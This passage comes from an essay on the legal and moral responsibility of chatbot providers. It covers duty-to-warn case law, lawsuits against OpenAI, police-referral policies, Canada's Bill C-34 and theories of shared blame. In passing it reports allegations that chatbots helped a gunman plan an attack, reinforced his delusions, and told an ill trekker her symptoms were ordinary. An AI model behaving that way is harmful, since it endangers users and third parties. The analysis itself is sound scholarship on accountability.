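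An earlier case shows that a company's reply can matter. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo. She alleged that a Yahoo executive promised to have them removed, but the company left them up. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo had been careless in doing what it undertook to do, because removing posts is part of a publisher's work. But the court let her pursue a claim that Yahoo broke its promise. OpenAI would have more trouble using Section 230 this way, since its own chatbot allegedly wrote the false reports.

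A notice of abuse can be false. A stalker could pose as a victim to find out whether someone uses ChatGPT or to get them banned, so OpenAI should check a notice before taking permanent action and shouldn't reveal anything about the account in its reply. In the meantime, it can suspend the account for a few days, which does little harm to an innocent user and doesn't require calling the police.

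## When must a provider alert someone outside?

A provider can check a notice or suspend an account on its own, but telling the police or a relative is a bigger step. The common law, which judges in the United States and England have built up case by case, has long imposed no general *duty to rescue* strangers. In *Buch v. Amory Manufacturing* (1898), a New Hampshire court imagined a man who sees a two-year-old on a railroad track and could easily carry the child to safety. If he does nothing, he may be "a ruthless savage and a moral monster", but he owes no damages. A few legislatures have created a duty to help. Vermont can fine people who fail to give reasonable help to someone in grave danger, and Germany and France make failing to help a crime.

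The common-law rule has protected even people who encouraged the danger. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a Pennsylvania widow alleged that a mine operator had taunted her husband into jumping into a deep trench of water and then let him drown. The state's supreme court held that the operator was not liable for the taunts or the failure to help, because the husband was an adult in full possession of his faculties. The trekker's provider could cite this case, but her family could answer that the husband could see the water, whereas the chatbot told the trekker that her symptoms were ordinary.

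The main exception is a *special relationship*, a tie that can oblige one party to protect or warn others. Innkeepers owe such care to their guests, schools to their pupils and jails to their prisoners, because these people depend on them for some of their safety. The people shot at Tumbler Ridge did not depend on OpenAI in this way. If their families rely on this exception, they have to argue that OpenAI's relationship with the attacker was enough to create a duty.

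### A therapist and a pastor

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from Tarasoff, and the psychologist's superior ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

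In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court allowed the parents of a woman killed by a patient to sue his therapists, but not the campus police. The court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. It recognized that therapy depends on confidentiality, but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

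California has since narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighborhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because he had not threatened an identifiable child. Under a statute first passed in 1985, therapists are liable for failing to protect others only if the patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. They can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police.

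*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) concerned Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old who had received counseling from pastors at a large church near Los Angeles. After a suicide attempt, he told two of them in the hospital that he was sorry it had failed. They assumed the hospital staff knew about his state of mind, and they told nobody. He killed himself soon after he left the hospital.

California's supreme court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist or otherwise prevent his suicide. They did not have the control over him that a hospital has over its patients. The court also doubted that judges could set a standard of competence for counselors of every denomination, and it feared that a duty would discourage people from seeking help.

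### Which of them does a chatbot provider resemble?

Like a therapist, a provider can learn things a user tells nobody else, and providers design their chatbots to respond sympathetically. If a user confides a plan to kill someone, the provider may be the only party able to prevent it, and calling the police would take little effort. OpenAI's lack of a therapist's license matters for the standard of care, because a court can measure a licensed therapist's mistake against the training that comes with the license. It is a weaker argument against any duty at all, because innkeepers owe their guests protection without a license in psychology.

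Providers also resemble the pastors. A provider cannot detain anyone, may not know a user's name or address, and usually knows only what the user chooses to type. There is no settled professional method for judging danger from a chat. Most users are asking about everyday things such as recipes or spreadsheets, so finding a special relationship with every account holder would stretch the concept a long way.

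But *Tarasoff* and *Nally* mostly concern different dangers. Tarasoff was a third party with no say in what Poddar did, whereas Nally was a danger only to himself. *Nally* is therefore little help to a pastor who hears a parishioner name an intended victim. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to require a psychiatrist to warn a suicidal patient's parents. So even if a provider is exactly like a therapist, *Tarasoff* doesn't oblige it to tell anyone about a suicidal user.

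For threats to others, it seems reasonable to make the duty depend on what people at the provider have read. A reviewer who reads a threat against a named person is in a similar position to a psychologist who hears one from a patient. The comparison is weaker when no employee has seen the conversation. California's rule for therapists would cover the Florida man who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend, and probably the alleged stalker whose chats named people he was targeting. It might not cover the Tumbler Ridge user, who, according to OpenAI, never named a target. Whether a victim can be identified matters when warning the victim is the only possible protection, but much less when the police can visit the person making the threat.

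The psychologist in *Tarasoff* did not encourage Poddar. If a chatbot did encourage an attacker, the victims' families may be able to rely on *Weirum* without having to prove a special relationship.

### The Florida State University lawsuit

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. State authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT told the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, when, where and how to attack (Martin, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Joshi also alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, failed to recognize what his messages meant when taken together, and never passed the conversations to a human reviewer. An OpenAI spokesperson denied wrongdoing (Fortune, 2026). Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed another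 suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

Joshi said in a statement that "OpenAI knew this would happen". In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360, it argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no obligation to give a warning that might have stopped him. Both could be right about what OpenAI knew. A company with hundreds of millions of users can be almost certain that one of them will attack somebody and still have no idea which one. That general knowledge is a reason to design the chatbot not to help attackers, but a company can warn the police only about a particular person.

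Joshi therefore needs to show that OpenAI should have noticed Ikner. Her proposed remedies include software that tracks signs of risk across conversations and more automatic referral to human reviewers. If his messages were as alarming as she alleges, a filter that missed them was either badly designed or designed to detect something else. OpenAI can reply that messages that seem sinister in hindsight may have looked like curiosity at the time.

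Florida's law on therapists doesn't help Joshi much. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a state appeals court declined to follow *Tarasoff*, partly because it doubted that psychiatrists could predict violence. The legislature has since required psychiatrists to tell the police about certain specific threats, but that requirement doesn't cover OpenAI. Joshi has a better argument under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), in which Florida's supreme court held that someone whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk must take care to prevent harm within it. She similarly alleges that ChatGPT created a zone of danger.

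She also argues that OpenAI took on a duty to the public by pledging in its charter to benefit "all of humanity". This is probably her weakest point because nobody at the university or at Tumbler Ridge was relying on OpenAI to watch for gunmen.

The parties also disagree about free speech. Joshi responded that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. As of early December 2026, no ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case is known.

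### The rules providers set for themselves

US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. It has generally let them decide whether to report threats of violence, and permits them to disclose messages if they believe in good faith that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The article was written with services that store users' posts in mind, and it is less clear whether it covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

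In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might refer a case to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". By February 26, 2026, it had loosened its rules enough that it would have reported the Tumbler Ridge user's messages, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026).

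The old threshold was suited to catching people who spelled out a plan's target, means and timing. The new one should catch more dangerous people who leave out those details, but it will also catch more harmless people who write such messages. OpenAI has not published enough to show how many of each it catches. It reported about 200 police referrals in a quarter, but not how many of those users turned out to be dangerous.

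OpenAI cited privacy when it chose not to refer self-harm cases to the police. Other reasons support treating self-harm differently from threats to others. A suicidal user knows about the danger and can still be offered help directly, while the potential victim of an attack has not consented to the risk and often doesn't know about it. OpenAI also estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, which is more than any police force could visit.

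OpenAI's rules are stricter for teenagers. When it introduced parental controls in September 2025, it said that a small team would review signs of self-harm. If a teenager seemed to be in acute distress, the team would contact the linked parent by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parent had opted out. OpenAI was also working out when to contact emergency services if it saw an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. These measures help only teenagers whose parents have linked an account. An alert could also harm a teenager whose distress is about a violent parent, so reviewers need to be able to withhold it.

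For adults, OpenAI's trusted contact scheme is the least intrusive kind of outside alert, because the user picks the person in advance. But many people will never pick anyone, and those who turn to AI because they are afraid of burdening others may be the least likely to name a friend.

Anthropic relies mostly on encouraging users to find help themselves. In December 2025, it described a classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk in Claude.ai conversations and displays a banner listing crisis services. Anthropic required users to be at least 18, so it had less reason to build alerts for parents. It has published no threshold for reports to the police, so users can't find out in advance what would lead to a report.

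### Ninety dangerous users and 10,000 false alarms

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot in a month, and 100 of them are about to attack someone. A filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones, so just under 1% of its flags are correct.

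The filter is still useful, because a flag raises the estimated chance that a user is dangerous from one in a million to about one in 112. That is a good reason to have a person read the conversation, but not to send officers to the user's home.

Now suppose human reviewers read every flagged conversation. They recognize 80% of the dangerous users and mistakenly refer 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
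|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the filter | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Referred by reviewers | 72 | about 200 | 26% |

Human review raises the share of alarms that are correct from under 1% to about a quarter. If each conversation takes half an hour to review, this takes about 5,000 hours a month, the work of about 32 full-time employees. It also means that strangers read the private conversations of 10,000 harmless people. The reviewers dismiss 18 dangerous users whom the filter had flagged. The filter missed another 10, so 28 dangerous users go unreported.

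A provider could make the filter more sensitive. If it caught 99% of dangerous users but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, equally accurate reviewers would refer about 79 dangerous users instead of 72. They would also refer 2,000 harmless people instead of 200, and the provider would need more than 300 reviewers. The seven extra referrals would be expensive, but few people would think the money wasted if one of them prevented a massacre.

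Whether the original 200 mistaken referrals are acceptable depends on what the police can do. If the police prevent half the attacks they hear about, the scheme prevents 36 attacks a month, which is a strong case for it. But if only one of the 100 million users is about to attack, the same filter and reviewers still refer about 200 harmless people, and the scheme prevents only about one attack every three months. The original estimate of how many users are about to attack is far too high for school shootings, and may be too low if "attack" includes beating a partner. A provider therefore has to decide which kinds of violence it is looking for before it can choose a sensible threshold.

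The calculation also assumes that reviewers can correct the filter's mistakes. They can do this best when they see evidence the filter missed or misjudged, such as a user's long history of writing crime fiction. If they see only the same three alarming sentences, they too may mistake a novelist's fiction for a real threat.

### Privacy, police visits and silence

In an Epoch Times article on Canada's proposed chatbot rules, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, argues that a company can't reliably find the few dangerous conversations without examining a vast number of lawful ones. If the company then reports doubtful cases to protect itself, the police receive private messages that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. Neilson therefore expects users to avoid subjects such as terrorism, crime and mental health.

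Limiting police reports would not prevent all of this harm, since providers scan conversations whether or not they call anyone. But a person has more to fear from a police file than from a classifier's score, so the objection is a good reason to keep the threshold for reporting high, send the police only the relevant messages and delete the rest. Those messages should include the chatbot's replies, because without them an officer can easily misread a threat made in a role-play that the chatbot suggested.

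A provider that calls the police about a suicidal user could contribute to the death it wants to prevent, because police visits can be dangerous, particularly for people in a mental health crisis. In a Washington Post database of fatal police shootings in the United States since 2015, about one in five of the people killed reportedly had a mental illness. In 2020, a police officer in New Brunswick, Canada, shot and killed 26-year-old Chantel Moore after going to check on her wellbeing.

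Crisis lines have other ways to respond. In 2016, Madelyn Gould and colleagues published a study of 491 calls to a US suicide prevention line from people whom counselors judged to be at imminent risk. The counselors got callers to cooperate in keeping themselves safe on 76.4% of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation on 24.6%. A chatbot provider has less information at first, since no person has spoken to the user. It could first offer a call with a trained person, and contact emergency services only if the user is in immediate danger and doesn't respond.

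The most serious objection is that people may stop confiding in chatbots. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot about them if he expects help, but not if he expects the police. If he then tells nobody, the reporting rule has made everyone less safe. A dissenting judge made this argument about therapists in *Tarasoff*, and there is some evidence for it. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states before and after they adopted different versions of the duty and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have said less, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. But the states differed in other ways, and therapists treat only a small share of people who kill, so an effect this large is hard to believe fully.

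No comparable study of chatbot users is known. They may react less than patients do because few of them know what gets reported, but their ignorance is not reassuring. Providers that want frank conversations should publish their reporting thresholds, so users can see that admitting to a violent thought is different from announcing a plan. Someone determined to avoid detection can still run a model with downloadable weights on their own computer, where no provider is monitoring the conversation. Reporting will therefore work best on people who are impulsive, ambivalent or hoping somebody will stop them. Raine's family says he wanted somebody to stop him.

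The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* warns Canadian ministers against starting with reporting, because it raises constitutional and privacy concerns and neglects how companies design their chatbots. The brief is right to put design first, because a chatbot that doesn't encourage an attack helps everyone who might be attacked, without anybody reading the conversation. But the former girlfriend in Florida wouldn't have learned she was in danger through better design, so a provider also needs a way to report the clearest cases.

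### Canada's Bill C-34

The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* describes a bill that the government introduced on June 10, 2026. The bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and place new duties on social media and chatbot services. The duties would apply to chatbots whose number of users reaches a threshold the government has yet to set, and to smaller ones it designates as posing a significant risk.

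Under the bill's text on the Parliament of Canada website, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or seriously injure someone else, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service. The service must be available at that moment and let the user talk to a person. Providers must also take adequate measures against chatbots encouraging suicide or serious violence, or manipulating users into attachments that could draw them away from other people.

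The bill requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when a provider should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national force, but it does not order providers to report anyone. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, but not suicide. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's old one because it doesn't say the risk must be imminent.

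Providers would also have to submit a digital safety plan disclosing the criteria and processes, "if any", that they use to decide on police referrals. The words "if any" apparently allow a provider to comply by saying that it has no criteria. The plan would also have to give the number of referrals, the agencies notified and the circumstances. The public version would omit the circumstances and anything that might prejudice an investigation. Canadians would still learn far more than they do now, but they would also need the number of false alarms to judge whether the criteria work.

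One provision would let employees tell the Commission about their company's safety measures and ask it to keep their identity confidential. This could help a reviewer whom a manager overrules. Such a report would be too slow to stop an attack planned for the next day, but it might expose a pattern of ignored recommendations.

The bill explicitly doesn't require companies to search proactively for harmful content, but a chatbot can't interrupt a conversation about suicide unless some software recognizes the subject. The software can do this during the conversation without a human reader or a permanent record, so the crisis rule is compatible with much more privacy than Neilson suggests in saying it would force companies to monitor everything. Large penalties could still make companies overcautious. They could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher criminal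 fines for the worst offenses, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*.

The bill might also affect lawsuits. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told The Canadian Press that cases like the one over Tumbler Ridge would be easier to argue once AI companies had specific legal responsibilities. A family could cite the Commission's guidelines as evidence of what a careful provider would have done, even though the guidelines are worded only as recommendations.

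As of December 5, 2026, none of this was law. The House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority in the House, so the bill will probably pass there. But an opposition member told the House that, by the government's estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules and guidance (quoted in Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). Until then, each provider will keep deciding for itself when to call the Canadian police.

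## Why is responsibility not a fixed amount to divide?

If we divide responsibility among several parties who failed the same person, their shares have to add up to 100%. We might give the trekker 40% for climbing, the chatbot's designers 40% for an adviser that flattered her, and the reviewer 20% for closing the file. Any further failure we found in one party would then reduce the others' shares.

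In "Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'" (2021), the philosopher Alex Kaiserman uses the term *pie fallacy* for the idea that responsibility for an outcome is like a pie of fixed size, so that a larger slice for one person leaves less for everyone else. Kaiserman builds on Michael Zimmerman, who argued in "Sharing Responsibility" (1985) that nobody becomes less responsible merely because others are responsible too.

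### Kaiserman's argument

According to Kaiserman, a person's responsibility for an outcome depends on how much their action contributed to it, how freely they acted, and whether they could have foreseen that kind of outcome. For example, a man who steals under a compulsion causes a loss but doesn't act freely. A woman who walks her dog on a bright day can't foresee that lightning will kill it.

These are all facts about the person, the outcome or the connection between them, not about how responsible anyone else is. If Kaiserman is right, we can fully work out one person's responsibility without working out anyone else's. He calls this view *Individualism* and tests it on cases where it seems to fail.

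One person's responsibility for a harm does not necessarily shrink when someone else is responsible too. Suppose two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. The first assassin is as responsible as if he had fired alone, because he did the same thing for the same reasons and his bullet did the same damage. Each assassin is *fully* responsible for the death, although neither is *solely* responsible. People easily confuse the two because they often call someone "wholly responsible" as a way of clearing everyone else.

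The case changes if the victim is so tough that it takes both bullets to kill him. Kaiserman thinks each assassin is then less responsible because each only contributed to the death, not because they divide a fixed amount of responsibility between them. To show this, he replaces the second assassin with a gun that goes off by itself on a shelf. Nobody else is responsible now, but the first assassin's contribution is as partial as before, so his responsibility is still reduced.

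Zimmerman sees no reduction even here, since every shot needs some help from circumstances, such as the victim's not wearing a bulletproof vest. The philosopher Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, points out that the answer depends on what we mean by causing. When it takes two bullets to kill, each assassin does less if causing means supplying the force, but more if it means making a difference, because either could have saved the man by not firing. Chockler and Halpern's measure follows the second idea, which is why the chatbot's degree of responsibility fell by half when the operator's schedule would have sent the trekker up anyway. Kaiserman's charge that they commit the pie fallacy seems unfair, because the chatbot's degree would fall just as much if a misprinted map, which was nobody's fault, would have sent her up. Chockler and Halpern disagree with him about causation, which doesn't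 commit them to a fixed amount of guilt.

In another kind of case, a man plants a bomb, but the fuse goes out, and a passing enemy of the victim relights it. The bomber seems less responsible than if the fuse had kept burning. His responsibility seems reduced by the same amount if lightning relights the fuse, even though lightning can't take over any of it, as the passer-by might seem to. In both versions, what the bomber did wasn't enough by itself to cause the death. The trekker's decision to climb may likewise show that the chatbot's encouragement wasn't enough by itself to cause what happened, but it doesn't transfer any of the provider's responsibility to the trekker.

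Kaiserman thinks manipulation doesn't always shift responsibility from the person who acts to the manipulator. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for ten people, and a man diverts it toward one, who dies. In Kaiserman's view, the man is equally responsible for that death whether the trolley broke loose by accident or a villain released it knowing the man would divert it, because he acts for the same reason either way. He may still deserve praise for saving ten people. But if the villain hypnotizes him into diverting the trolley, he isn't responsible, because he isn't acting for any reason of his own. A chatbot's influence can fall between these cases if it gives a user reasons to act and also weakens the user's ability to weigh them.

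Kaiserman's last cases concern groups. In one, a terrorist kills someone on behalf of his organization, which may have just expelled him without his knowledge. Even if the organization is responsible only if he is still a member, his own responsibility is the same either way, because he does the same thing with the same intention. Likewise, each employee's responsibility for what a company does doesn't shrink as the company hires more people.

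### The reviewer's mistake and the chatbot's design

Suppose the trekker's family first learns that the designers never tested how the chatbot answers people who are ill. A month later, they learn that a reviewer read her messages and closed the file. The reviewer's mistake does not reduce the designers' blame, because they still skipped the tests and could foresee the danger just as well. A power cut that stopped all reviews that night would not have excused the design either.

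The discovery leaves the provider as a whole worse off, because it is responsible for both its designers and its reviewers and now has two failures to explain.

A chatbot's design can still be at fault when a user behaves badly. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) discusses people who ask a chatbot to "demonstrate" that a treatment works and then present the result as a fair summary of the evidence. These users are responsible for framing the task deceptively, but the model's design also contributes if the model readily complies.

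New information can still change our view of the designers' responsibility if it concerns their own connection to the death. If the chat log shows that the trekker had set off before she read any encouragement, the encouragement may not have contributed to her death. That would weaken the case against the designers even if nobody else had done anything wrong.

### When one party's conduct changes another's responsibility

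Under individualism, one person can change another's responsibility by changing what the other knows or can do. In one of Kaiserman's examples, someone secretly gives a man a drug that makes him violent. The man isn't responsible for the harm he does, because he has lost control of his actions. He would have the same excuse if a disease had made him violent.

Deception can similarly reduce a person's blame. The chatbot told the trekker that her symptoms were ordinary, so she didn't know what she was risking. An honest mistake in a guidebook would have excused her just as much. Users can deceive providers too. If a man planning an attack tells ChatGPT that he is writing a thriller, a reviewer who believes him is less to blame for closing the file, but only if the story was convincing.

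Someone can also lose control to another person. When a manager overrules a reviewer who wants to call the police, the reviewer becomes less responsible for nobody calling, even if the manager had excellent reasons. The reviewer remains responsible for what they can still do, such as taking the case to someone more senior.

Blame is harder to judge when people rely on someone else to catch mistakes. Suppose a company assures its designers that trained staff will read every flagged conversation within an hour, so the designers release a model that sometimes misses signs of illness. If they had good reason to believe the company at the time, they are less to blame for releasing the model, whether or not a reviewer later makes a mistake. Designers who know that the review team can't keep up don't have this excuse, however badly a particular reviewer behaves. The company can hardly use it either,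 because it decides how many reviewers to hire.

### Does sharing lessen guilt?

People often feel less guilty about something they did with others. Some therapists use this by asking patients with excessive guilt to draw a pie chart of how responsible each person was for what happened. Kaiserman mentions the exercise and doesn't question that it helps.

Filling in the chart may rightly ease a mother's guilt over her son's death if it helps her realize that he hid his messages and she had no way of knowing about them. She has then corrected a mistake about what she could have foreseen. But an executive who ignored a warning shouldn't feel less guilty merely because the chart also lists six colleagues. If adding people were enough to reduce guilt, a company could nearly eliminate each person's guilt by involving more people in every decision.

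As Kiener explains it, Zimmerman rejects this because the presence of other wrongdoers is neither an excuse nor a justification. It doesn't show that you couldn't help what you did or that you were right to do it. Someone who gives in to serious threats from a group may be less to blame, but that is because the threats limited their freedom, and a single person could make the same threats.

### The Shapley value

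A more technical objection is that mathematicians already know how to divide responsibility fairly. The usual method is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. If the parties join a group one at a time, each can be credited with whatever its arrival adds. A party's Shapley value is the average of its credits over every possible order of arrival.

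Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use it to divide blame. They first measure how much a group could have lowered the probability of a bad outcome, adjusting for the burden on its members. Leaving that burden aside, suppose better design would have lowered the trekker's risk of death by 60 percentage points, and a better reviewer would have lowered it by 40. Together they would have lowered it by 80 rather than 100, because in some cases either one alone would have saved her.

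| Order | Added by the designers | Added by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Designers first | 60 | 20 |
| Reviewer first | 40 | 40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 30 |

The two values add up to 80, the amount for the whole group. If the provider had employed no reviewer, the designers would have been the whole group, with a value of 60. Adding a careless reviewer lowers their value to 50, although the design is just as bad. If these values measured how responsible the designers are, the provider could make them less responsible by hiring a careless reviewer.

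The values add up because Friedenberg and Halpern assume *Efficiency*, the axiom that all of a group's blame must go to its members. Their other two axioms are that renaming the parties changes nothing, and that someone who contributes at least as much to every group's blame in one situation as in another must get at least as much blame in the first. The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies all three axioms, but this doesn't show that responsibility obeys them. Friedenberg and Halpern think the philosopher David Cooper would reject Efficiency. He compared group responsibility to a stew, whose flavor comes from the combination and can't be divided among the ingredients.

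Other methods don't require the same total. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proposes a method that replaces Efficiency with a weaker condition to gain other properties. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* keeps the Shapley value but uses it only to compare players within one game. On that reading, we shouldn't compare the designers' 60 with their 50.

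The Shapley value also depends on what we choose to divide. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to measure causal responsibility, and a party that contributes nothing gets zero. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2026) uses it to divide losses when one canceled contract forces further cancellations along a supply chain. Its rule makes even firms that the cancellations never reach pay something, to give every firm a reason to keep the total loss low. That may be a sensible contract, but nobody would say those firms were to blame.

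### Many hands

The opposite failure is that everyone contributes a little and nobody answers for the result. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) named this the *problem of many hands*. At a provider, one engineer might shorten the safety tests, a manager might hire too few reviewers, and a lawyer might write vague instructions for them. Each lapse seems minor, and each person can blame the others.

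They may also argue that a colleague would have made the same decision. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects this excuse because each colleague could use it in turn, leaving nobody responsible. Executives also cannot excuse themselves by saying that they didn't foresee a particular employee's mistake. They are responsible if they should have expected mistakes of that kind, as when a company rewards its staff for finishing quickly.

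Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen who all overfish a lake, although ten would be enough to wipe out the fish. Each correctly believes that fishing less himself would change nothing, so judged alone he has almost no blame. The Shapley value avoids that result by dividing the group's blame equally, giving each fisherman a hundredth. But with 1,000 fishermen, each would get only a thousandth for doing the same thing. Individualism suggests asking what each one did, what he knew, and whether he could have helped organize a limit on fishing.

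In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. An inquiry found failings throughout the operating company, but a manslaughter case against its employees collapsed. The company communicated so badly that prosecutors couldn't show the accused had known about earlier sailings with the doors open. Kaiserman looks further back, as we do when we blame drunk drivers for drinking before they lost control. Managers can be responsible for leaving a company so disorganized that warnings never reach them. The same would apply to executives at a chatbot provider who never hear what their reviewers recommend.

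Thompson worries that a disaster can exceed the sum of everyone's mistakes, so that some responsibility is left over after we have blamed each person as much as they deserve. This seems to assume again that responsibility has a fixed total. If it doesn't, small mistakes don't have to add up to a large disaster, and nothing is left over. Thompson still has a good proposal for preventing the next disaster. An organization should name particular people to oversee its structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they leave a known flaw in place. These people need to be independent and to know the organization well, which is difficult because insiders tend to know the most and be the least independent.

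Making every member of a team responsible is usually thought to fail because responsibility "diffuses". *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) examines when naming a single person solves this problem. A chatbot provider could name one person to answer for the reviewers' instructions and workload. That person would need the power to change them, or the company would only be choosing a scapegoat in advance. Naming someone also shouldn't clear the others, since an engineer who hides a test result is no less responsible when a colleague is in charge of safety.

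### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that when a machine learns, there may be nobody it is fair to blame for what it does. People are responsible only for what they can sufficiently control and foresee. Normally, the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects. But a machine that changes its own rules while in use may do something neither could predict. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that learns from traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses a business meeting, causing considerable financial damage.

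*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) extends the argument to chatbots that lonely people use as counselors. No engineer, provider, regulator or user controls a particular reply, so each can blame the system's complexity, a pattern the paper calls "mutual deflection".

This requires too much control. A dog's owner can't predict whom it will bite, but can know that it bites and keep it on a leash. A provider that knows its model sometimes encourages people in danger can likewise delay the release, add safeguards or warn users, even if it can't predict the next bad reply. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the danger. Much of what the families allege about chatbots is this kind of failure. A provider is also better placed than the elevator's manufacturer, because a chatbot's underlying model usually doesn't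 change during a conversation, so the provider can test the same model that users will get.

Matthias also considers having a human expert check everything a machine produces, but objects that nobody would then need the machine. Providers instead have people check only the flagged conversations, which at least gives someone the chance to act on a bad reply.

In response to Matthias, Daniel Tigard denies in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates a responsibility gap, while John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome. Even if Danaher is right about tragic choices, in which every option is bad, telling a sick trekker to go down isn't such a choice.

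Kiener thinks AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. On this view, people who cause harm of a kind they had a duty to guard against owe the victims an answer, even if they did nothing wrong. A truck driver who hits a child through pure bad luck still owes the parents an account of what happened. By the same reasoning, engineers, testers, executives and users may all owe an answer when an AI system causes harm. Kiener sees this as a dilemma because we can't question them all, and picking only some would be arbitrary.

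For chatbots, it makes sense to ask the provider for an explanation first, because it has the records and can question its own staff. It might show that it tested the model well, warned users clearly and responded properly to every flag. In that case, perhaps there is truly nobody at the company to blame. We already accept this when careful drivers and surgeons cause harm.

### What does have to add up

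Courts divide fault into percentages mainly to decide who pays for a loss. The loss is a fixed amount, but that doesn't mean responsibility is. Suppose a jury assigns a provider 20% of the fault because the trek operator was far more reckless. In another case, the provider behaves in the same way, but the operator makes only a trivial slip, and the jury assigns the provider 80%. The provider's conduct is equally bad in both cases, and its share is larger in the second only because the operator was more careful.

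Blaming one party more doesn't require blaming another less. The trekker's family can blame both the designers and the reviewer as much as each deserves, and an apology from one doesn't replace the apology the other owes. A state can also fine two companies for the same incident without reducing either fine, if the fines are meant to punish rather than compensate.

Duties to prevent harm don't shrink when more people have them, either. Two lifeguards must each watch the whole pool unless they agree to watch different halves. Once one has rescued a swimmer, the other no longer has to, but neither can assume beforehand that the other will.

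Compensation for one injury is different because the size of the loss limits what the family can claim. If the trekker's death costs her family $1 million in lost income, they are owed $1 million for that loss whether one party is responsible or five. Once the provider has paid $600,000, the others owe the family at most $400,000 between them.

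## How do people divide the blame in experiments?

Jurors may treat responsibility as if it had a fixed total, even if it doesn't. Psychologists study how people assign responsibility by describing a fictional incident to volunteers and asking how much each party caused it or deserves blame. Most of the chatbot lawsuits are still far from reaching a jury, so these experiments offer an early clue to how jurors might react.

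### An AI that hacks a bank

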